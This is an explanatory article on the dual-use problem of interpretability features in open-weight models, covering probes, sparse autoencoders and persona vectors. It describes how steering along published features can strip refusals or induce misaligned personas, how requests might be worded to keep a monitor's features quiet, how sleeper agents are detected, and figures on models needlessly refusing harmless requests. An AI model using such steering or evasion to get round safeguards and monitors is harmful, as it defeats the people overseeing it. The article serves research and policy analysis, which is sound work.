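# Interpretability features that can detect harm and remove safeguards: the dual-use problem in open-weight models

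## Features, safeguards and open weights

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Researchers have found patterns inside language models that accompany toxic text, harmful requests and the model's own refusals, and they publish tools that let anyone find and read those patterns. A company can use these tools to detect misuse of its model. Someone who has downloaded a model can use the same tools and can also change the patterns, so a tool built for monitoring might help them remove a safeguard. Whether publishing the tools is a mistake depends on several claims, some technical and some about policy. Judging those claims requires a rough idea of what the patterns are and where a model's safeguards are located.

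### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, which adjust the numbers using the model's parameters, or weights. The weights are themselves numbers, produced by training. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for a token at one layer. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers, and each activation is 4,096 numbers long, according to the Qwen Team's technical report *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

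Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the layers of a transformer add to the list instead of replacing it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the work of layer $\ell$ in two steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the list. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term comes from a block that processes each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Anything an early layer adds to it remains available to later layers, so it is a natural place to look for information the model has extracted from a text, and to interfere with the model's processing.

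A single position in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept its own combination of many numbers. An activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a combination is a direction in that space. Only 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly at right angles, which is enough if few concepts occur at once. However, Barez and colleagues point out that single positions can respond to several concepts even in networks with enough positions for each concept to have its own.

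A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept or behaviour. To measure how strongly a feature $\phi$ is present in an activation $h$, researchers multiply each number in $h$ by the matching number in $\phi$ and add up the products, written $\phi^\top h$. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong version all concepts do, and in its weak version only some. The evidence favours the weak version, since researchers have found concepts that models represent in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

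Their definition of a feature is stricter than the one above. They require the structure to be causally relevant to the concept, so that increasing or suppressing it changes what the model does. Under that definition, any feature can by stipulation be used to change behaviour. Under the looser definition, this has to be tested case by case. The looser definition fits how people talk about the entries in published collections, most of which nobody has tested in this way.

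### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. To detect harmful requests, a researcher could collect a few thousand requests labeled "harmful" or "harmless", run them through the model and store the activation at one layer for each. She then fits a classifier, often logistic regression, that predicts the label from the stored numbers. For Qwen3-8B, a linear probe would consist of 4,096 weights, one for each number in the activation, and an offset. Training adjusts these to match the labels as closely as possible and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe's trained weights are also a direction, so the probe provides both a detector and a feature.

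An even simpler method is to average each group's activations and take the difference between the two averages. Barez and colleagues describe a detector of this kind that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The contrasting texts could be as simple as a question asking whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. Scores along the resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

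A probe's accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but later layers may never use it. The probe may also have learned something correlated with the property, such as certain common words. Researchers guard against part of this with control tasks, in which they train the same kind of probe on random labels and count only the accuracy above that baseline. Even a probe that passes this check gives no evidence that changing the activations along its direction would change the model's behaviour.

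A probe also requires the researcher to know in advance what she is looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and it works like this:

1. The encoder takes an activation and computes a score for every entry in the dictionary, which has many more entries than the activation has numbers.
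2. A sparsity rule sets all but a few of the scores to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by the direction that belongs to its entry and adds the results, which gives a reconstruction of the original activation.

Training compares the reconstruction with the original over a large body of text and adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the difference. The standard version minimises $\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of the activation $h$, $z$ is the list of scores and $\lambda$ sets how heavily large scores are penalised. Without this sparsity penalty, the network could rebuild every activation from thousands of entries at once, and no entry would need to mean anything on its own.

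For Qwen3-8B, the Qwen Team trained dictionaries of roughly 64,000 entries, sixteen times the length of the activation, and kept only the 50 or 100 highest scores for each token. The team released 14 groups of such autoencoders, covering every layer of seven models. A published set like this is called an SAE suite. There are others for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and they can be accessed on the website Neuronpedia.

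Dictionary entries are numbered but unlabelled after training. One way to label them is to collect the passages in which an entry scores highest and have a stronger language model summarise what they share, which is practical for whole dictionaries. The other way is to start with a concept and look for entries that respond to it. To find toxicity features, the Qwen Team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts in each of 13 languages, counted how often each entry was active in each set, and ranked the entries by the difference. Both methods show what a feature responds to, but not what the rest of the model does with it. Barez and colleagues list confusing a plausible label with a causal role among the field's common mistakes.

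### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful use. Some safeguards are part of the model. The most familiar is refusal. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, the developer trains it further to decline requests it treats as harmful, such as a request for help with a weapon. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training text. OpenAI did both for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI taught the models to refuse illicit requests and filtered the training data for hazardous biological knowledge. Filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material, whereas safety training often suppresses abilities without removing them, according to research cited by Barez and colleagues.

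Other safeguards are outside the model. When a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, an input filter can block a dangerous question before the model receives it, and an output filter can block a dangerous answer before it reaches the user. The company can also add standing instructions to every conversation and close the accounts of people who break its rules. It may also run a monitor, which reads activations or text during use and flags what looks harmful. A probe or an SAE feature for harmful requests would typically be part of such a monitor.

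Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the safeguards built into them. Filters and monitors are separate programs, and whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report, noted that anyone with the technical background can write their own code to run a model without its safety filters. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which helps businesses that want one, but switching it off is trivial. OpenAI published a "model card" for gpt-oss instead of its usual "system card" because others would build the systems around the model, and some of them would have to recreate the protections that OpenAI supplies in its own products.

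A published feature therefore protects people only if the open model's operator chooses to use it for that purpose. A hospital running the model on its own machines can benefit from a monitor based on a toxicity feature, but someone who wants the model for harmful purposes will leave the monitor out and lose nothing. If the feature also has a harmful use, that person can pursue it without anyone's cooperation.

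### Dual use and the five premises

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when it can serve both protective and harmful ends. Barez and colleagues call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use", because whatever helps a researcher understand and modify a model also helps an attacker. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) releases autoencoders for small and medium-sized models and describes them as carrying "no demonstrated dual-use risk". The two statements are compatible, because a technique can be open to misuse in principle without anyone having shown that a particular set of files poses that risk. The dispute over publication is mostly about how to treat risks that are possible in principle but have not been demonstrated.

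An attacker could profit from a published feature in more than one way. Knowing which features a monitor watches, he could word his requests so that those features stay quiet, and for this he needs no control over the model at all. The worry about open weights is more direct, and as an argument it runs as follows:

1. A feature that can be read can be written to. Whoever can measure a direction in the activations can also add or subtract it, a technique known as steering.
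2. Writing to a feature found for detection can weaken a safeguard.
3. With open weights, nobody can prevent the writing.
4. Publishing the feature adds appreciably to what a misuser could already do. The technical name for this added harm is marginal risk.
5. Restricting publication would prevent more harm than it costs.

If all five premises are true, researchers should withhold at least some features and tools for open-weight models, but the argument as it stands needs every one of them. Experiments on models can settle the first two. Premise 4 requires a comparison with the other means a misuser has, and premise 5 also involves a judgement about the value of open research. Barez and colleagues, for instance, accept that interpretability research is dual-use but reject this as a reason to restrict it.

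### Why nobody can prevent the writing

Premise 3 depends on what it means to release weights, and the evidence on this is nearly one-sided. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Many people call such models "open source", but the release usually leaves out the training data and training code. The smaller gpt-oss model takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. When people run a model on their own machine, its activations are numbers in that machine's memory, which they can overwrite as freely as any other data. A customer who uses a closed model through a company's server sends and receives text, and normally has no access to the activations in between.

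Developers of open models acknowledge that they lose control of a model once they release it. OpenAI warned that determined attackers could train the refusals out of gpt-oss, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. Before the release, it therefore trained harmful versions of the larger model itself, and concluded that even these stayed below its "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber risk. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, takes the same view of release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with the research organisation Concordia AI. The framework notes that a developer can release a closed model later but cannot withdraw an open one.

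Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference between closed and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, an update made the closed model GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. They also count thousands of open text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

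The largest open models need a great deal of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. But one capable person can alter a model and share the copy with many people who could not have altered it themselves.

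Developers can also try to make the trained safeguards harder to undo. Casper and colleagues think that this can at best make harmful retraining sufficiently onerous, since enough retraining on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses a proposed method that would encrypt the parameters so that only holders of a key could modify the model, and describes such approaches as early-stage and technically demanding. If such a method worked, premise 3 would be false for the models that used it. The premise is true for open-weight models as developers release them today, whatever the kind of alteration, including retraining that doesn't use a published feature.

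## Reading a feature and changing it

Premise 1 is that anyone who can read a feature can also write to it. Reading and writing are both short calculations on an activation. But the best direction for reading may not be the best for writing, and most of the interesting evidence on the premise concerns this difference.

### The two formulas

A sparse autoencoder computes the score of one dictionary entry like this:

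$$z = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the entry's encoder direction, and $w \cdot h$ is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The offset $b$ is a single number learned in training. If $b$ is negative, the sum must exceed the threshold $-b$ for the score $z$ to be positive. Taking the maximum with zero replaces negative results with zero, so $z$ is never negative. Qwen-Scope's sparsity rule can then set a positive score to zero.

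The Qwen Team writes steering as

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $h'$ is the altered activation from which the model continues its work, $d$ is the feature's direction, and $\alpha$ is a number that sets how far to push. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The model's weights stay as they were, so the effect ends when the user stops adding $\alpha d$. With a sparse autoencoder, $d$ is normally the entry's decoder direction.

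As a toy example of how the two formulas interact, suppose that activations had only two numbers and that one feature, with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -1$, responded to Chinese text. For a token with $h = (1, 2)$, the reading is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 - 1 = 1.2$. Steering against the feature with $d = w$ and $\alpha = -1.2$ changes the activation to $(0.28, 1.04)$ and lowers the reading to $0.168 + 0.832 - 1 = 0$. Using the same $\alpha$ with $d = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $w$, changes the activation to $(0.04, 2.72)$. The activation has moved just as far, but the reading is still $0.024 + 2.176 - 1 = 1.2$.

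In general, steering changes the sum inside the reading formula by $\alpha (w \cdot d)$, so only the part of the push along $w$ affects the reading. The direction $(1, 0)$ lies partly along $w$, so the same push along it would lower the reading to 0.48.

The language model doesn't use $w$, which belongs to an autoencoder trained afterwards. The model's later layers respond to their own directions. Suppose that in the toy model, the tendency to continue in Chinese depends only on the second number of the activation, which starts at 2. The push along $w$ lowers the reading to 0 but the second number only to 1.04, so about half of the tendency remains. The perpendicular push leaves the reading at 1.2 but raises the second number to 2.72, which strengthens the tendency. Someone watching only the reading would wrongly conclude that the first push had removed the feature and that the second had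 done nothing.

The distinction between encoder and decoder directions therefore matters. The encoder direction is trained to estimate how strongly a feature is present, and the decoder direction is trained to supply what the feature contributes to the activation. A published autoencoder contains both, so anyone who downloads it to read a feature also gets a direction for steering the model. Experiments are needed to determine whether steering along that direction does anything useful.

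### Language and repetition in Qwen

The Qwen Team illustrates steering with two language features. In the first example, a Qwen3 model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked features by how strongly they responded to the faulty answer, found a highly active Chinese-language feature, and suppressed it during generation. The answer then stayed in English. In the second, the model was continuing a story written in modern Chinese, and activating a feature for classical Chinese moved the continuation towards a classical literary style. These hand-picked examples show that steering can work, but the team doesn't report how many prompts it tried or how often steering failed.

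In controlled tests elsewhere in the same report, the team tracked the Chinese feature in answers that slipped into Chinese. In all five models examined, the feature's score, measured before any negative values were set to zero, rose over the tokens leading up to the switch. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch made switches rarer, and subtracting more of it made them rarer still. Subtracting the feature of an irrelevant language had almost no effect. This comparison is important because any large enough disturbance might have disrupted the model's Chinese.

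The team also found features that become more active when a model gets stuck repeating itself. Amplifying them made normal answers repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in answers that were prone to it. But the features were also active when a user had asked the model to repeat a question or when it copied out multiple-choice options, so they seem to represent repetition in general. The team therefore decided against training the model to suppress them, since this could have damaged its ability to repeat text when people need it to.

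Steering towards good answers worked less well. The team had hoped to use it to produce better examples for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. But steering alone did not produce correct answers to problems that take several precise steps, and it could make the text less fluent. The team concluded that undesirable behaviour is easier to induce than correct behaviour, and switched to using steering to generate bad examples for the model to learn to avoid. This difference could help people who want to misuse a model, though anyone who wants working instructions for something dangerous also needs the answers to be correct. Steering that removed a model's caution but made it less competent would be of limited use to them.

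### One direction for monitoring and steering

The Qwen Team also turns toxicity features into a classifier, which requires only the reading formula. In an early example of deliberately using a single feature for both operations, *SCAR* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), the researchers trained an autoencoder on Meta's Llama 3 8B with an extra term in the training objective that made one entry's score follow human-readable labels such as "toxic". They could then read the entry to detect toxicity and scale it to control toxicity. Turning it down reduced the toxicity of the model's continuations by about 15% on average and by up to 30% for highly toxic prompts, while scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. Turning it up made the output more toxic, and they warn that others could misuse the method in this way. When they tried to steer with an autoencoder trained without the labels,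 the model produced nonsense.

Anthropic's work on persona vectors (Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single direction both to read a character trait and to change it, without an autoencoder. The original traits were evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) and hallucination (making things up), according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same method and describes the steps. The researchers give the model contrasting instructions, so that some of its answers show the trait and others do not. A second model judges the answers, and the researchers discard those that did not come out as intended. They then take the difference between the two groups' average activations at each layer, which gives one vector per layer. The detector for sleeper agents also came from a difference in average activations.

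*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists monitoring and steering among the uses of persona vectors. A developer can measure how far a model's activations lie along the "sycophancy" vector, and can subtract the vector if further training has made the model more sycophantic. Here the toy example's $d$ and $w$ are the same direction, so steering always changes the reading. A changed reading doesn't guarantee changed behaviour, but *Where is the Mind?* reports that adding the vectors induced the bad behaviour and subtracting them suppressed it.

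Other groups have since tested persona vectors on open-weight models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses a design typical of this work. For each persona, the researchers combined 20 prompts with five phrasings of the instruction that brings out the trait, and had OLMo-3 7B generate 100 answers. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait and whether the text was still coherent. The effect of steering is the trait score with steering minus the score without it.

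*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng and Emami, 2026) is the widest test of persona vectors so far, covering 53 traits on two open-weight models. Some traits, including all nine that concern carrying out tasks, were already present without steering. Others were latent, and steering could amplify them. The largest gains were on hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, which the models do not show by default. For a third group, which included "evil", the standard method failed to produce a usable vector, although Zeng and Emami recovered one for "evil" by other means. The standard method probably failed because it needs answers that show the trait, and a model that refuses to play the part doesn't produce any. Zeng and Emami conclude that persona vectors are more useful for studying how a model's behaviour is organised than for controlling it.

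### OpenAI's persona features

OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to study similar traits and explain emergent misalignment, a side effect of training. If a developer trains GPT-4o further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, the model begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features responsible in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

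They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary entries on the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. They then ran 44 test questions through the chat model before and after the bad training and selected the 1,000 entries whose average score had risen most. Up to this point they had only read features. Next they steered the original model with each of these candidates and kept the ten that made it most misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent. Subtracting any of these ten from the badly trained models made them less misaligned.

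The entry with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. With this feature added, GPT-4o answered in the style of a comically evil character. It also works as a detector, for several purposes:

| What they used the feature to detect | Result |
|---|---|
| Misaligned versus aligned versions of the model | No errors among the versions trained on their synthetic datasets |
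| Prompts asking the model to adopt a rule-breaking persona, versus ordinary prompts | AUROC 0.96 |
| The same prompts, versus other attempts to get around refusals | AUROC 0.93 |
| Bad examples in the training data | Score rises once 5% of the examples are bad |

The last result is the most useful to a developer because the feature gave a warning at 5% bad examples, when the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was much less active in models that Wang and colleagues trained on human-written datasets. Some of these models also gave a few malicious answers, but those models were often incoherent as well, which may explain the malicious answers.

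Steering with the toxic persona feature also has fairly specific effects. Adding it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did. No single feature produced a pattern of bad behaviour that matched any of the misaligned models.

The study is good evidence that one feature can serve for both monitoring and steering, but weak evidence about how common such features are, because Wang and colleagues chose the ten that passed both tests. From the 1,000 entries that had risen after bad training, they kept only those with the strongest effect on behaviour. The other 990 may also work as detectors, but the selection doesn't show how many would have been useful for steering.

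GPT-4o is also a closed model, so only OpenAI could run this experiment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on four open-weight models. Steering with single features made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. It also brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misalignment.

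### How often a good detector is a good control

The best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the best direction for steering with it. Suppose that, in the two-number toy model, Chinese texts score 1 higher than English texts on both numbers on average, so the mean difference is $(1, 1)$. Suppose also that, among texts in the same language, the two numbers vary independently, with a variance of 4 for the first and 1 for the second. A good detector should then rely less on the first number, because it is noisier. The best weights are each number's mean difference divided by its variance, which gives $(0.25, 1)$. But turning a typical English activation into a typical Chinese one requires adding $(1, 1)$. Steering with the detector's weights would change the first number only a quarter as much as the second.

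With thousands of numbers that vary together, the same calculation is $w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1} \Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ is a table of how the activations vary within each class. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions ranging from an adjusted detector of this kind to the plain mean difference. They used three open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so they compared the directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences.

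The best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. On truthfulness, however, steering with the best detector shifted the model towards true answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference. On sentiment, the two steered about equally well. Directions between them did better than either, though much of that advantage disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering. Across ten layers, three models and both concepts, steering worked better with directions nearer the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations. The best detector could therefore be used to steer every model, but its effect on truthfulness was weak.

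They also transferred directions from one model to another. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. A transferred mean difference had 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own, and it did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set beforehand, so this is only a tendency. If it holds up, a feature published for one model will help more with monitoring a different model than with steering it.

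In sparse autoencoders, the features that detect a concept are often not the ones that can steer the output toward it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the words that its decoder direction should promote, then tested whether those words also trigger the feature and whether amplifying the feature makes them more likely in the output. Features in early layers tended to pass the first test, those in late layers tended to pass the second, and few passed both. One early feature responds reliably to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did not steer the model's output toward that concept, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly.

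About 60% of the sampled entries had almost no measurable effect on the words they should promote. That figure may overstate how many are useless for steering, because the test counts only particular words. A feature that changes the tone of a whole answer, as the toxic persona feature does, could score badly on the test.

Choosing features by their effect on the output can greatly improve steering. Arad and colleagues tested this on *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores detection and steering separately on 500 concepts. At one layer of the larger Gemma model, the steering score rose from 0.293 without selection to 0.546 with the strictest selection. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored higher, at 1.075.

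Some of this selection is possible before anyone steers the model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the arrangement of an autoencoder's decoder directions, particularly how close each is to its neighbours, partly predicts how hard an entry is to steer. On Qwen3-8B, it predicted whether an entry would respond to steering, but not how strong a push the responsive entries needed. The predictions were moderately accurate, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.82 depending on the condition. They were weaker in deep layers, where steering often required a stronger push than the study allowed.

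Premise 1 is therefore true as a claim about access. Anyone who has an open model's weights and a published feature can read the feature and steer the model along it, and steering is no harder to carry out than reading. But a feature published because it detects well may steer weakly or not at all. This is a modest obstacle to a patient user, who can try many features and keep those that work, as OpenAI did with its 1,000 candidates. The user can also sort texts into two groups with a good detector, and the difference between the groups' mean activations may steer better than the detector does.

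## How well features detect toxicity and harmful requests

Premise 5 is a comparison between the harm that restricting publication would prevent and what would be lost. Much of the loss would be public detectors, so the comparison depends on how well published features detect harm and whether defenders have something better. Qwen-Scope's toxicity classifier is a good first example because it consists entirely of features that anyone can download.

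### A toxicity classifier made of a few features

The Qwen Team built the classifier for two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, in 13 languages, from English and Chinese to Amharic and Tatar. For each language, it ranked features by how much more often they are active in toxic texts than in clean ones, and kept another 500 texts of each kind for testing. A feature counts as active in a text if its score is above zero for at least one token, so its rating is

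$$\Delta_f = P(\text{active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{clean})$$

At each layer, the team kept the top 1, 2, 5 or 10 features. The classifier labels a new text toxic if any of these features is active anywhere in it. The classifier has no weights to train, and a moderator can trace each decision to a feature and token.

For example, suppose one feature is active in 70% of toxic texts and 4% of clean ones, so $\Delta_f = 0.66$, and a second is active in 50% and 6%. If the two are independent within each group, together they flag $1 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 85\%$ of toxic texts and $1 - 0.96 \times 0.94 \approx 10\%$ of clean ones. Adding a third feature, active in 30% and 8%, raises these figures to about 90% and 17%. Such classifiers are usually scored by F1, which combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. With equal numbers of toxic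 and clean texts, F1 is 0.80 for the first feature alone and 0.87 for the first two. The third feature doesn't improve F1 because the added false positives offset the gain in toxic texts caught.

The real classifier showed a similar pattern. In English, both models reached an F1 above 0.90 at their best layer, and using more than a few features helped little. The best layers were in the middle and later parts of the models. The team picked the best layer by its score on the test texts, so the reported results are slightly better than they would be on new texts.

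An F1 of 0.90 could mean that the classifier catches 450 of the 500 toxic texts and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 clean ones. In most real traffic, toxic messages are much rarer than that. If 1,000 out of 100,000 messages were toxic, a classifier with these error rates would catch 900 of them and wrongly flag 9,900 clean messages, so only one flag in twelve would be correct. Such a classifier is accurate enough to sort training data or choose messages for a person to review, but not to block users automatically.

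The team then applied the English features to the other languages without searching for new ones. They worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, and less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. When the team searched for features in each language separately, related languages shared more of their top ten features than distant ones, and the overlap was largest in the middle layers. English features also transferred better in the larger model. Toxicity features therefore seem to respond partly to something shared across languages and partly to the vocabulary of particular languages. Someone who used the English features to monitor Amharic would get weaker protection, and would need labelled Amharic texts to measure how much weaker.

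The layer whose best feature has the highest $\Delta_f$ is usually the best layer for classification or close to it, so users can choose a layer without testing them all. If no single layer is strong, they can combine the best features of several layers, which helped most in the harder languages. Users also need only a few hundred labelled texts per language, which a small organisation could collect. With that amount, a tenth of the selection data, the average score across the languages was still about 99% of the original.

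Success at detecting toxic text is only weak evidence that features can detect harmful requests. People can ask politely for help with a weapon, or write insults without asking for anything dangerous.

### Finding gaps in safety training

The Qwen Team also used features to improve a model's refusals. Safety training data tends to leave out rare kinds of harmful request, and the people who write it can't easily tell what they have missed. The dictionary of an autoencoder gives them a list to check against. The procedure had four steps:

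1. A language model read a description of each feature and rated its relevance to safety training.
2. The team ran existing safety data through the autoencoder and looked for relevant features that no example activated.
3. For each missing feature, a language model wrote a direct request and disguised versions of it. It added a refusal if the request was harmful and a normal answer if it was harmless.
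4. The team kept an example only if it activated the intended feature.

The features came from layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. The new examples covered 99.74% of the target features, while the same number of safety examples written without targets left a substantial share uncovered. Step 4 makes high coverage almost inevitable, however, so the more important test is how a model behaves after training on the examples. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general instructions and various sets of safety data, then tested it on harmful and harmless requests:

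| Safety data added | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 120,000 existing examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 untargeted new examples | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 feature-targeted new examples | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

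Safety accuracy is the average of the share of harmful requests stopped and the share of harmless requests answered. By this measure, 8,000 examples with feature targeting did almost as well as 120,000 without it. Harmful requests succeeded slightly more often with feature targeting than with 8,000 existing examples, so the whole gain came from fewer needless refusals, although the Qwen Team describes it as an improvement in safety. The gain is still valuable, since refusing a third of harmless requests frustrates users and gives users of an open model a reason to remove its refusals altogether. Scores on general ability tests changed little.

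A probe could not have done the same job, because the team was looking for topics that nobody had thought to include.

### Who decides what counts as unsafe

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) published a collection of features specifically for safety. They trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and described 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. To find these features, they took texts on a sensitive theme and had a language model rewrite each one without the theme, changing as little else as possible. They kept a feature if it was active in more than 20% of the originals and if originals made up more than 75% of the texts that activated it. The 20% threshold is low because a single feature often covers only a small part of a theme. A monitor for the whole theme would therefore need many features.

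A language model then wrote a description of each feature, and a second model used the description to predict where in a text the feature would be active. With the best of three describing models, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. 80% of the descriptions scored above 0.2, the threshold above which Weng and colleagues treat a description as interpretable. Many descriptions therefore capture only part of what a feature responds to, so features need testing before they are chosen for a monitor.

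Two of their case studies show how such a monitor could fail. In one, they asked the model about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites. Three features tracked adult content on most of them but were barely active for OnlyFans, even though the model confidently classified the site as adult. The other case study traced how the model processed a request related to child sexual abuse. When the request was in English, features for the relevant concepts became active and the model refused, but in Hindi those features were weak or inactive and the model didn't refuse. If this is common, a monitor using these features would miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse, which is where a second safeguard would be most useful. The evidence is mostly correlational, although in a preliminary test, amplifying one feature more than tripled the rate of unsafe responses.

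Another problem is that some labels reflect a text's subject rather than any danger it poses. One text that Weng and colleagues label "politics" and "cult" asks for a question about computer code, written in the voice of a persecuted member of the Almighty God Church. In the rewritten version, the speaker is a Baptist. Both requests are harmless. A feature that separated such pairs would respond to religious affiliation, and someone could use it to find or silence members of the group. Similarly, an example under "terror" describes a shooting game in which terrorists have occupied a military camp, and its rewrite changes the terrorists to enemy forces.

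Any detector trained or selected with labelled examples reflects decisions of this kind. Whoever defined the more than 70 risk categories in *Safe-SAIL* made such decisions, as did the people who labelled the toxicity texts for Qwen's classifier. Publication at least lets outsiders examine these decisions and discard features they object to, which the customers of a company with a private monitor usually cannot do.

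### SAE features compared with probes

The Qwen Team did not compare its classifier with a trained probe. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already made such a comparison in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), for the harder task of detecting harmful intent. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests contained jailbreaks, phrasings designed to get past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones quoted harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The final test used different request collections, jailbreaks and harmless tasks from those in training.

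A linear probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of input and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single SAE features were much worse and could not fit the training data. A combination of around 20 features did well on familiar inputs but was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

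Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe with thousands of weights can pick up many accidental patterns in the training data, and they thought a detector limited to a few meaningful features would avoid these. One reason it didn't work is that autoencoders lose information. When they trained a probe on an autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar inputs and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. Another possibility is that harmful intent is too vague, or depends too much on the labellers' values, to correspond to a few features. They could not tell how much each reason contributed. The experiment, together with negative results from other groups, led their team to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

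The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for separating the two groups of requests seemed to respond to question marks. Some of the harmless requests were questions, while all of the harmful ones were instructions, so a detector could score well without recognising harm. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probe, so the probe's success was partly due to the autoencoder.

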